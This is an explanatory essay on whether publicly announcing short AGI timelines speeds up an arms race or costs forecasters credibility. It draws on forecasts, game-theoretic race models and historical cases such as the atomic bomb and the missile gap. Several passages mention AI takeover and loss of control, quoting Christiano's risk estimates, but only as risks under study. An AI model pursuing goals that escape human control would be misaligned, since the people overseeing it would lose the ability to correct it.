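# Does Announcing That AGI Is Near Help or Harm Safety? Race Risks, Credibility and the Evidence

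## What short-timeline claims are and why announcing them is disputed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence means AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach such a milestone, and a short timeline puts AGI roughly five years away or less. Company heads, forecasters, safety researchers and campaigners have told the public that AGI or something like it is near, often adding that the world is not ready.

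Whether people who expect AGI soon should say so is a separate question from whether they are right. Supporters argue that people cannot prepare for something they do not expect. Critics fear that the message speeds up a race, in which companies or states give up safety for speed because they fear a rival will get there first. They also fear that the speakers will lose credibility if the predicted dates pass without AGI, perhaps just before the danger becomes real.

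### Dates, probabilities and thresholds

Definitions of AGI vary, and the differences matter more as the technology improves. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 Forethought essay, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can see it and plan for it, but once they are in the mist they cannot say at which step they entered. Ord notes that a piece in *Nature* argued in February 2026 that existing systems should count as AGI. Forecasters therefore choose their own thresholds, and two who both name 2030 may be predicting different things.

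A single year also leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. Ord's example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario and has published his probabilities for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". His single most likely year (the mode) is 2028, but his median, the date by which he gives a 50% chance of arrival, is 2030. The median is later because the forecast has a long tail, including a 10% chance that such AI arrives only after 2050. Ord writes that most people take a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining". A listener who hears only "2028" will call Kokotajlo wrong if that year ends without such a system, even though he gave only a 27% chance of its arrival by 2028.

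### Who says that AGI is near

Company heads have made the most widely heard claims. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later he changed his forecast to "possibly" by then and almost certainly by 2030. Around the same time Sam Altman said that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind shortened his estimate from about ten years to between three and five. These executives may well believe what they say, but they also raise money and recruit staff to build what they are predicting, so listeners have some reason to discount their claims.

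Forecasters such as Kokotajlo have less to sell, and offer their estimates mainly as an aid to planning. Campaigners want a political result, and for some the exact date hardly matters. Holly Elmore, who wrote *Enough about AI timelines* (Elmore, 2025) as leader of PauseAI US, thinks the risk has been "too high and too close" for years, but endorses no particular timeline. The group protests and lobbies for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models.

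Safety researchers usually speak out to change what AI companies do. The most prominent recent case is Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI models on human feedback and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in autumn 2026. Christiano had long expected AI to take off fairly gradually and safely, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), but in September warned of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In November Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto hosted by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that the first lecture opened with "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that a person trying to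 stop them would have as little chance as one trying to stop the US military.

Christiano gave numbers a few days later in a podcast interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He estimated "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow, and put the risk of takeover over the same year closer to 10% than to 1%. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, included "We could be 12 months away" in the episode's title. The title is accurate but leaves out the odds, and Christiano's figures make it twice as likely that superintelligence will not arrive in those 12 months. If it has not arrived by November 2027, some people will remember the title but not that Christiano gave it only a 1/3 chance.

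Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) gave a different picture in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in the same week as the lectures. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and report that in their tests expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents had written. In their view, many company heads and some of the industry's fiercest critics wrongly assume that superintelligence would remove such obstacles. If they are right, a government that knows when a capability will arrive still knows rather little about when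 the consequences will reach it.

### The case for announcing

Part of the case for announcing short timelines is honesty. A researcher who sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year and keeps quiet leaves other people believing something the researcher thinks is badly wrong. In the *broad timelines* comment thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where people often discuss AI risk, Ord rejected the usual scientific norm of waiting for strong evidence before speaking about this subject, because the stakes are very high and policymakers need the partial evidence that exists. Another participant argued that it can be prudent to warn of a serious risk that may come much sooner than people expect, even when the speaker thinks it less than 50% likely to come that soon.

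Preparation also takes time. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano thinks better security would take months at least, and possibly six to twelve. If so, a warning one year ahead is barely early enough, and a warning that waits for certainty would come too late. Ord makes a similar argument about governments, saying that the uncertainty will probably not lift until events are already under way.

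Short-timeline claims may also matter politically, because a legislature with many other problems may act on AI only if it thinks the matter is urgent. Replying to Elmore, the commenter tlevin wrote that empirically grounded forecasts had already brought AGI to the attention of people in governments who would otherwise have been working on other things. tlevin also thought that specific forecasts could counter a vague sense that AI is inevitable and nothing can be done. These claims come from someone who values such forecasting, and they would be more convincing with examples.

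Some defences of early warning don't show that public announcements are needed. A commenter on the forum post *how i hope the ea community will respond to the ai bubble* conceded that people who overestimate how near AGI is will lose credibility, but held that even a 10% chance is more than enough to justify working on the problem. That chance may justify the work, but people can do it for years without publicly giving a date.

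### The fear of a race

The worry about a race is older than the current forecasts. Ozzie Gooen, in the same discussion of Elmore's post, recalled that the AI safety community used to discourage people from promoting the subject in public because it was so easy to do damage. A commenter called titotal argued that investors who become convinced of short timelines, but not of the need to care about catastrophe, will rush to put money into AI, which will make the timelines shorter and more dangerous.

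Ben West, the corresponding author of a paper he suspected Elmore had in mind, replied that he had worried about this before publication but had not seen it happen. In West's experience, people who sincerely accept short timelines are nearly always frightened by them, and those who are not frightened tend to mean only that AI companies will earn a great deal. He admitted that the people who contact him are not a representative sample. Even if he is right, an investor can do harm without holding the frightening belief, because expecting AI companies to earn a great deal is reason enough to invest.

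Governments raise the same problem on a larger scale. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) describes September 2026 as a month in which safety fears took over public discussion of AI. An Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In the same month, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". The timing doesn't show that the warnings prompted the speech, and Trump has other reasons to talk about winning. But the speech does show that a leader can take the technology's power seriously and conclude that the right response is to build it first.

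Part of Christiano's case for a halt is that an adversary could steal the models or methods and race ahead while American companies slowed down for safety. An official who hears this might conclude that the companies should stop until their security improves, as Christiano wants, but might equally conclude that a rival is close behind.

### The fear of lost credibility

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies global risks at the University of Cambridge, described the other worry in a 2023 forum post, *A note of caution about recent AI risk coverage*. That spring, leading scientists and company heads had signed warnings about extinction from AI, and political leaders had begun to respond. Ó hÉigeartaigh feared that the campaign had been "too successful too soon". His intuition was that AI capable of such harm was something like 15 to 40 years away, but press coverage suggested far more urgency.

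Ó hÉigeartaigh asked readers to imagine 2028 in a world where the longer forecast is right. People have the benefits of AI, along with the everyday harms that AI ethics specialists had stressed, but there has been no catastrophe. The alarm of 2023 looks silly, and the politicians who staked their reputations on it are embarrassed. Yet the dangerous period is only beginning, and leaders are now harder to persuade than if nobody had warned them. Ó hÉigeartaigh still thought the warnings might prove necessary. He advised saying plainly that nobody knows the date, that it could well be more than a decade off, and that the work has to start now regardless. He also urged campaigners to cooperate with AI ethics researchers, who might appear to have been right.

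One reader answered that AI would keep doing impressive things even if dangerous AI were 20 or 30 years away. People in 2033 would therefore see that more was coming, and few would think the advocates of 2023 had cried wolf. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counter-argument and "plausible-to-likely". Another reader disagreed, arguing that impressive systems that help people and do no large-scale harm could make the public more relaxed, and that critics would say the doomsayers had tried to hold back something wonderful.

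More than three years later, the first reply is holding up well. Progress has not stalled. According to Constantin, Christiano says he changed his mind partly because OpenAI and Anthropic systems produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. The public has not stopped listening either. By Sinha's count, safety fears have dominated the discussion at least once a year since 2023. But the test Ó hÉigeartaigh described applies only if AGI is still far off, and nobody yet knows whether it is.

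A run of failed warnings does not by itself show that the person giving them has poor judgement. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* gives the example of a doctor who advises a patient not to take 100 mg of an untested drug. The patient takes it anyway and is fine, and the doctor then advises against a higher dose. Anyone who warns about a threshold without knowing where it lies will be wrong each time until it is reached, however sensible they are.

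How much trust a speaker should lose when a predicted date passes depends on what the speaker said. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that Kokotajlo's forecast of a 27% chance of such AI by 2028 is sound, or that there is no chance. If 2028 ends without it, the listener's trust in the forecast should fall from 50% to about 42%, because the forecast gave that outcome a 73% chance and the other view made it certain. If the listener had heard a flat promise of AGI by 2028, trust should fall to zero. Real audiences may not reason like this, and they may never have heard the percentage.

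### Whether timelines persuade anyone

Elmore's complaint in April 2025 was mainly about planning. She argued that a good intervention should work across a wide range of dates, and that a plan that every new forecast upsets was too fragile to begin with. She had seen people drop projects that would have peaked in 2029, or rule out a doctorate, because they treated the median date as a deadline.

Elmore made her argument about persuasion in replies to readers. She wrote that timelines create panic, encourage people to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the evidence behind it, and leave the audience to work out what to do. She would rather convince people that AI development is dangerous and tell them how to handle it.

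Several readers defended the forecasts. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AGI for a general audience, said that most of the wider world had never heard the arguments for short timelines, though he agreed that it is usually better to discuss specific capabilities than "AGI". Another reader, tlevin, said that dates affect real choices, such as when donors should spend, and whether the current US administration will make the key decisions. Neel Nanda took a middle position, saying that the difference between 2, 5 and 20 years matters for decisions but that much finer distinctions often do not. Elmore granted that some people still don't know what they need to know, so the remaining disagreement was about who still needs convincing and what would convince them.

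Participants in the thread also disagreed about how political influence works. One cited the researcher Carl Shulman's view that pushing for a pause too early might spoil the chance of one later, when AI is improving tremendously fast and a pause would matter most. Elmore answered that ideas need time to spread, and that an alarming incident will build support for a pause only if people have already heard of the idea. Another reader quoted the researcher Evan Hubinger, who had pointed out that US presidents gain influence from legislative victories instead of using it up. That point doesn't apply to people whose predicted date for AGI has passed, because they have not won a victory.

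### What evidence can test

Much of this disagreement is about facts. An announcement can help or harm only through a series of events, and researchers can examine each step separately.

If hearing that AGI is near changes few people's minds, announcing it will do less good than some hope and less harm than others fear. The wording may matter. One participant in the *broad timelines* thread had tried telling people that AGI "could well be between 2030 and 2040", and found that most thought this vague and unhelpful. The audience matters too. West suggested that an investor such as Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, probably thinks he has better information than any published forecast, in which case publishing one adds little.

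Belief then has to lead to action, and the same belief can lead a voter to support regulation and a minister to support a crash programme. Researchers studying this link have to separate the effect of the announcement from that of the technology, since an impressive new model may influence investment and government policy whether or not anyone has predicted a year for AGI.

The last link is the loss of credibility when a predicted date passes without AGI. Ord expects some of this in 2027, because so many news outlets reported the AI 2027 scenario as a sharp prediction when its authors had meant it as an illustration. A public that remembers one missed year could also dismiss the wider community around them, including people who never named a year.

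## Game-theoretic models of how news of AGI's nearness affects a race

When a government comes to believe AGI is near, its best choice depends on what it expects its rivals to do. Game theory is the mathematical study of such decisions. A modeller lists the players, their options and what each outcome is worth to them, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice.

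The best-known models of AI races show which beliefs make players take more risks, so a public announcement that AGI is near would have to change those beliefs to do harm or good. The models do not include such an announcement.

### How teams choose their level of safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk, because the losers never finish their AIs.

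When µ is large, skill matters more than risk-taking. If µ is 0.5, a team that drops all its precautions will beat any team that keeps all its precautions. If µ is 10, dropping precautions seldom changes who wins.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

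If none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, even its own, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But it is also more likely to cause a disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams keep lowering safety until the gain no longer exceeds this loss, at s = µ/(en).

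Armstrong and colleagues solved the same problem for teams that know only their own capability (private information) and for teams that know everyone's (public information). With private information, weak teams take the most risk. With public information, the winner's safety level depends on Δ, its lead in capability over the runner-up. The last two columns of the table show the formulas' results for two teams.

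| What teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Chance of disaster | e = 1, µ = 2 | e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), or 0 if µ ≥ en | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability, x | x/k, where k = en − e + 1 | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) if µ < k; otherwise kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)); if µ > e, add (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) | 42% | 67% |

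Ignorance is safest in both examples, and Armstrong and colleagues found that this holds generally. They called the effect an information hazard, a risk from spreading true information.

Whether public information is more dangerous than private information depends on enmity and on µ, which measures how much skill matters. When information is private, only weak teams gamble, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When information is public, even a very capable leader gambles if the runner-up is close behind. As µ grows, the chance of a close contest falls as 1/µ, but the chance that all n teams are weak falls much faster, as 1/µⁿ. Public information is therefore more dangerous when skill matters a great deal.

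Adding teams can also raise the risk. At e = 1 and µ = 2, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 0 to 60%, even when no team knows anyone's capability. News could therefore do harm by attracting new competitors, even if it revealed nothing about capabilities. Under private information with a large µ, however, extra teams can lower the risk because they make a weak team less likely to win.

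### When disclosure makes a race safer

In that model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1, 77% when m is 6 and 98% when m is 20.

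More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by cutting corners. Disclosure can raise or lower the risk. Two states compete less when they learn they are far apart, since the laggard has little hope of catching up and the leader has little fear of losing, but they cut precautions sharply when they learn they are close. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6 and riskier when it is above.

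Secrecy can therefore be dangerous, because a state that wrongly believes it is behind may gamble to catch up, as Emery-Xu and colleagues think the United States did over Soviet missiles in the late 1950s. A laggard's hostility to the leader also matters. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

### From relative capability to nearness

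These results concern who is ahead. The United States and China cannot tell which of them is leading from a forecast that AGI is two years away, so applying the models to such a forecast requires further assumptions.

Teams might learn about their own capability from the forecast. Armstrong and colleagues remarked in 2013 that AI organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work, so they were effectively ignorant of their own capability. A credible claim that current methods will soon reach AGI would remove some of that ignorance, which raises the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model. This probably applies more to governments now than to the leading AI companies, which have watched their own methods improve for years.

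The forecast might also make the race look more decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a state expecting rapid or certain progress probably believes m is high, and warn that unfounded hype about imminent human-level AI could raise the risk unnecessarily. When they wrote, they could cite experts who thought such AI was decades away. The case for rapid progress is far stronger today, but they assumed the link between speed and decisiveness, and luck could still largely determine the winner even if AGI were two years away.

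Third, the news may raise the stakes. If the technology is powerful enough, a state may find losing intolerable even if it feels little hatred for its rival, and this counts as enmity in both models. For two teams that know nothing, with µ at 1, increasing enmity (e) from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 0 to 50%.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, include timing in a model built for RAND, an American research organisation. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B, and both lose c if either accelerates. If only one country accelerates, the other reaches AGI first with probability x, which is below one half.

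A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and incurs a cost of c. If the gain is larger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating regardless of what the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. If the cost is larger, they are in a coordination game, in which each does better by matching the other's choice.

In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries collect interim returns instead. These are C for each country if both keep to the baseline, and F for one that accelerates alone. If both countries commit to a fixed pace, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

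((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

News that AGI is near lowers p, which gives more weight to what happens when AGI arrives and less to the interim returns. Suppose the news raises the chance of arrival in each round from 10% to 50%. If accelerating towards AGI brings a net gain of 1 when AGI arrives, but restraint yields 0.5 more in the meantime, restraint is an equilibrium before the news but not afterwards. If accelerating instead brings a net loss of 1 when AGI arrives, but yields 0.5 more in the meantime, restraint becomes an equilibrium only after the news. The second case is plausible because companies earn money from better models long before AGI, and the danger may seem remote until AGI is close.

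*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, likewise suggests that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

### An illustration with invented payoffs

The conflict is easier to see in a simpler, hypothetical game in which two states each choose between restraint and racing. If both choose restraint, each gets a payoff of 4. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

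If a state thinks its rival will show restraint with probability q, its expected payoff is 4q from restraint and 3q + (1 − q) from racing. Restraint is better when q is above 0.5.

| What the news changes | Racing alone pays | Both racing pays each | Restraint is best when q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| The prize for racing alone rises by 0.8 | 3.8 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Racing looks more dangerous, by 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
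| Both | 3 | 0.2 | 0.17 |

Before the news, a state that thinks its rival is 70% likely to hold back would hold back too. It would switch to racing if it heard only about the bigger prize, but not if it heard only about the danger. If the prize for racing alone rose above 4, racing would be the better choice even if the state were certain its rival would hold back.

The fall to 0.1 depends on the generous assumption that a state that holds back escapes the danger its rival creates. The harm from an uncontrolled AI would not be confined to the state that built it. If the state that holds back also loses 0.8 when its rival races, the threshold falls only to about 0.36. Fear of a shared disaster still favours restraint, but less strongly, because a state cannot protect itself by holding back alone.

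### Whether restraint depends on fear of losing control

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states deciding whether to build superintelligence are already in a game like this one, which they call a trust dilemma. They adopt the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, whose view gained support in 2024 when a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

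If so, they argue, a state that races puts itself in extreme danger. A rival might attack its data centres before the project succeeded. If the project did succeed, the state might lose control of a system stronger than any army. If it kept control, the few people in command of the system could overpower the country's democratic institutions.

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. Even if it is unlikely, there is a danger of war if a state believes that a rival's superintelligence would leave it defenceless. An announcement that superintelligence is near strengthens that belief, which could deter a government from starting a project or lead its rival to attack one.

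The danger to democracy does not require loss of control either. But it may restrain leaders less than Katzke and Futerman hope, because those who decide whether to race may expect to hold the resulting power themselves. Their trust dilemma also assumes that states want security more than dominance. A state that wanted dominance, did not fear losing control and thought it could finish before anyone attacked would have good reason to race even if its rival held back.

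Fear of losing control is also not always enough to make a state hold back. In one example, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, which it considers just as bad. A state that cares only about its own survival will then go ahead. Telling it that the danger is real does not change its choice unless its estimate of the chance of losing control rises above 20%, or an agreement lowers the chance of a Chinese project below 10%.

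Katzke and Futerman think such an agreement is feasible because other states could observe the enormous data centres a superintelligence project would need, and because imperfect inspection is enough when both sides prefer restraint. They concede that more efficient algorithms could make projects harder to spot.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, worked out how bad loss of control must look before a pause serves a state's own interest. In their model two states each race or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Winning safely is worth 1 and a catastrophe costs C, which can be much larger than 1. For equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty, their formulas give three outcomes:

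- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if it expects the other to pause.
- If C is above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

When one state is well ahead there can be a further outcome, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

This argument depends entirely on leaders believing that they could lose control of AGI. If C is zero, the two equal states race. Roussel and colleagues recognise that the outcome depends on how large leaders believe C to be, and they cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the new AI safety institutes as signs that leaders' estimates are rising. That evidence shows growing concern, but not that any head of government thinks a catastrophe would be several times as bad as winning the prize would be good. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with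 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Their affiliation does not affect the algebra, but it is a reason to check the optimistic reading of the polls.

Another result in the paper seems to count against announcing short timelines. Doubling the model's uncertainty lowers the two thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2, which makes a pause much easier to justify. Roussel and colleagues describe this as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and conclude that certainty encourages racing. But in their formulas one of the two states always wins, however high the uncertainty. The number measures how far luck decides the winner, the reverse of decisiveness in the work of Emery-Xu and colleagues. A government could become certain that superintelligence is coming without learning how much a small lead improves its chance of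 winning.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make their case in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* without a formal model. They describe three risks: being overtaken by a rival, starting a war and losing control of AI. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races, and governments can fear them without believing that AI could escape control.

Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now. This leads policymakers to underestimate the risk of losing control, but it also makes them less likely to launch a preventive war. A convincing announcement would therefore correct their view of the risk but make preventive war more likely. They also see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and worry that American talk of a race could push China into one. On this view,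 an announcement that presents AGI as a contest could do harm even if its date is right.

Rendall and colleagues also show why believing that humans could lose control of AI can lead to racing. They quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. They also discuss Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that a large American lead would leave time to work on safety. Anyone who accepts this argument has more reason to get further ahead when the danger is greater. Rendall and colleagues reply that nothing guarantees a government would use its lead that way, and that the current US administration has shown little concern for the problem.

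### What the models can and cannot show

We can use models to test whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and these models count against the claims that news of AGI's nearness must start a race and that fear of catastrophe must stop one. They also show what a critic or supporter of announcements would need to establish, such as whether officials who hear the news raise their estimate of the prize by more than their estimate of the danger.

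These models need inputs that nobody has measured, such as the enmity between the United States and China on a scale from 0 to 1 and the decisiveness of the race between them. Roussel and colleagues based the 15% risk in their model on surveys of AI researchers, but governments may believe the risk is quite different. The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker, although presidents face elections and companies have their own reasons to hurry.

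Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries have the same information and draw the same conclusions from it. A public announcement may break that assumption, because each government has to guess how the other interpreted the news. In the illustration above, suppose a state does not believe the announcement, so its own payoffs stay the same, but thinks its rival believes it. If the state's estimate of the chance that its rival will show restraint drops from 60% to 40%, it will race.

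## Historical races that began from beliefs about a rival's progress

Governments have previously raced against rivals who turned out not to be racing. People debating AGI often cite three cases: the atomic bomb, the "missile gap" of the late 1950s and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. In each case, experts warned that a rival might soon have a decisive technology, and the United States spent heavily in response. The experts were wrong about different things, so the cases do not all support the same conclusion.

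### The atomic bomb

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for about six years. In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium nuclei can split, and other scientists soon saw that a chain reaction might be possible. Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, so in August 1939 he helped prepare a warning to President Roosevelt for Albert Einstein to sign.

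Einstein (1939) was cautious in *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*. He called a chain reaction "almost certain" in the immediate future, but bombs "much less certain", and thought they might be too heavy to carry by air. His evidence about Germany was thin. The country had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and scientists in Berlin were repeating American experiments. He asked for a permanent contact between the government and the physicists, a secure supply of uranium and more money for experiments. He did not ask for a crash programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, though people sometimes describe the letter that way.

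Roosevelt approved a serious bomb programme only in October 1941, two years after he received the letter. By then physicists had a much better idea of how a bomb would work. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees in Britain, had set out the essentials in a short memorandum in March 1940, which led to a British government study. Einstein and Szilard drew the US government's attention to the subject, but the British work did not depend on them.

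Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) conclude in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* that German scientists never produced anything like that memorandum and that Germany never started a bomb programme. The army took over uranium research when war broke out, but in the winter of 1941–42 it judged that the work could not affect the outcome of the war and handed it to a civilian council. Germany spent about 10 million marks on nuclear research during the war, or roughly $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate, while the Manhattan Project cost $2 billion.

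Historians disagree about how far behind the Germans were when the army withdrew. Mark Walker considers the German and American efforts comparable until the summer of 1942. Reed (2025), in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, replies that British and American reports had already covered critical mass, triggering and the likely size of the explosion by then, and that the Germans had nothing equivalent. Neither thinks Germany went on to make the enormous industrial effort a bomb required.

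The Allies learned this slowly. Peierls read German physics journals during the first years of the war and was reassured to find well-known physicists still publishing on other subjects. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, saw a German paper that suggested ignorance of a decisive point, but he warned that the ignorance might be faked. Officials who suspect that reassuring evidence is faked need a great deal of it before they relax. Preston (2017) likewise argues that the Allies went to such lengths because they were both uncertain and afraid of the worst case.

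By November 1944, the scientific head of an American mission investigating Germany's bomb program had concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. The American project did not slow down. It had employed about 125,000 people at its peak that summer, and Popp and colleagues think its momentum and cost had by then ruled out stopping. The war with Japan was also still going on, although Joseph Rotblat, one of the project's scientists, says in IEER's *Always the Target*, "We never worried that the Japanese would have the bomb."

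Rotblat resigned when he heard that Germany had given up its bomb project, and was the only scientist to do so. He recalls in *Rotblat Account* that the most common reason colleagues gave for staying was to find out whether the calculations were right. Others hoped to save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists were content to let someone else decide how to use their work. Security officials forbade him to tell anyone at Los Alamos why he was leaving, so his example could not persuade others.

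### Whether the warning was a mistake

The harshest judgement of Szilard and Einstein is that they sped up the development of nuclear weapons to beat a rival who was not competing. On this view, the bomb might otherwise have arrived as much as a decade later, since no American government would have spent 0.4% of national income on it in a single peacetime year. International control might have been easier to negotiate after Stalin's death in 1953.

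This is possible, but it depends on many conditions. Britain was already studying the bomb, and its scientists would still have had reason to press the Americans for help. The Soviet Union also had capable physicists. Szilard's six years of silence had not stopped scientists in Berlin from discovering fission.

The warning also looks reasonable given what people knew in 1939. Fission was a German discovery, so Allied scientists had good grounds to think that Germany might be ahead, according to an article in The New York Review of Books. Looking back, Popp and colleagues rule out a German uranium bomb but think that a determined project begun by about mid-1940 might have produced a few plutonium bombs. German scientists learned of the plutonium route that June from an American journal article. They did little with it, but Szilard could not have counted on that a year earlier, when keeping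 quiet risked leaving Hitler with the only atomic bombs in the world.

The stronger criticism is that nearly everyone kept working on the project in 1944, even as the original reason for it was disappearing. Neither the letter nor the programme that followed included a condition for stopping. A person can therefore defend the warning and still regret how governments acted on it.

### The missile gap

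The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. In November, a panel of experts warned President Eisenhower in the Gaither Report that the United States was becoming vulnerable to Soviet missiles. Daniel Ellsberg, who spent the summer of 1958 at RAND, describes the alarm in his memoir *The Doomsday Machine*. According to secret estimates, the Soviet Union would have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, or perhaps as early as 1959 with a crash effort, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground.

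Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks that summer, and later turned down RAND's generous pension plan because he did not expect to live long enough to collect. Some people who work on AI risk have found his description similar to their own workplaces, where some colleagues also do not bother with pensions.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by falsely boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Ellsberg recalls learning in 1961 that the Soviet Union had four ICBMs, when the United States had about forty. The official American estimate that September was higher, at 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, but still below the American total. In June, American intelligence agencies had estimated 50 to 100.

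Ellsberg also concluded from the small number of Soviet missiles that the analysts had been wrong about Soviet intentions as well as missile production. He reasoned that those few years were the Soviet Union's only chance to disarm the United States by surprise, and it had not made the effort.

The error lasted partly because of secrecy. The Army and Navy had doubted the high estimates, but few people outside the government could weigh their objections against the Air Force's estimates. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and it is still unclear how much he believed in it. The public did not hear a full official correction until October 1961, when Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, gave a speech that Ellsberg had helped shape.

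The correction did not slow the American build-up. People who had asked for more missiles because they believed the United States was behind did not ask for fewer when they learned it was ahead, and by 1967 the country had more than 1,000 ICBMs. Fear of a gap cannot explain all of them, since the armed services and manufacturers had their own reasons to want missiles, and the Soviet Union was by then building in earnest.

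Telling the truth carried some risk too. Khrushchev learned from Gilpatric's speech that his bluff had failed, and a year later he put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for his shortage of ICBMs.

### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 the Japanese government launched a ten-year project to build computers that could reason. Its planners wanted machines that would work out what a user needed and then do it, using many processors at once and a programming language based on logic. The project was ending by June 1992, when, according to a *New York Times* report reprinted in part in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, it had cost $400 million and missed many of its goals. The computer industry had moved in another direction, and Japan was offering the software free to anyone.

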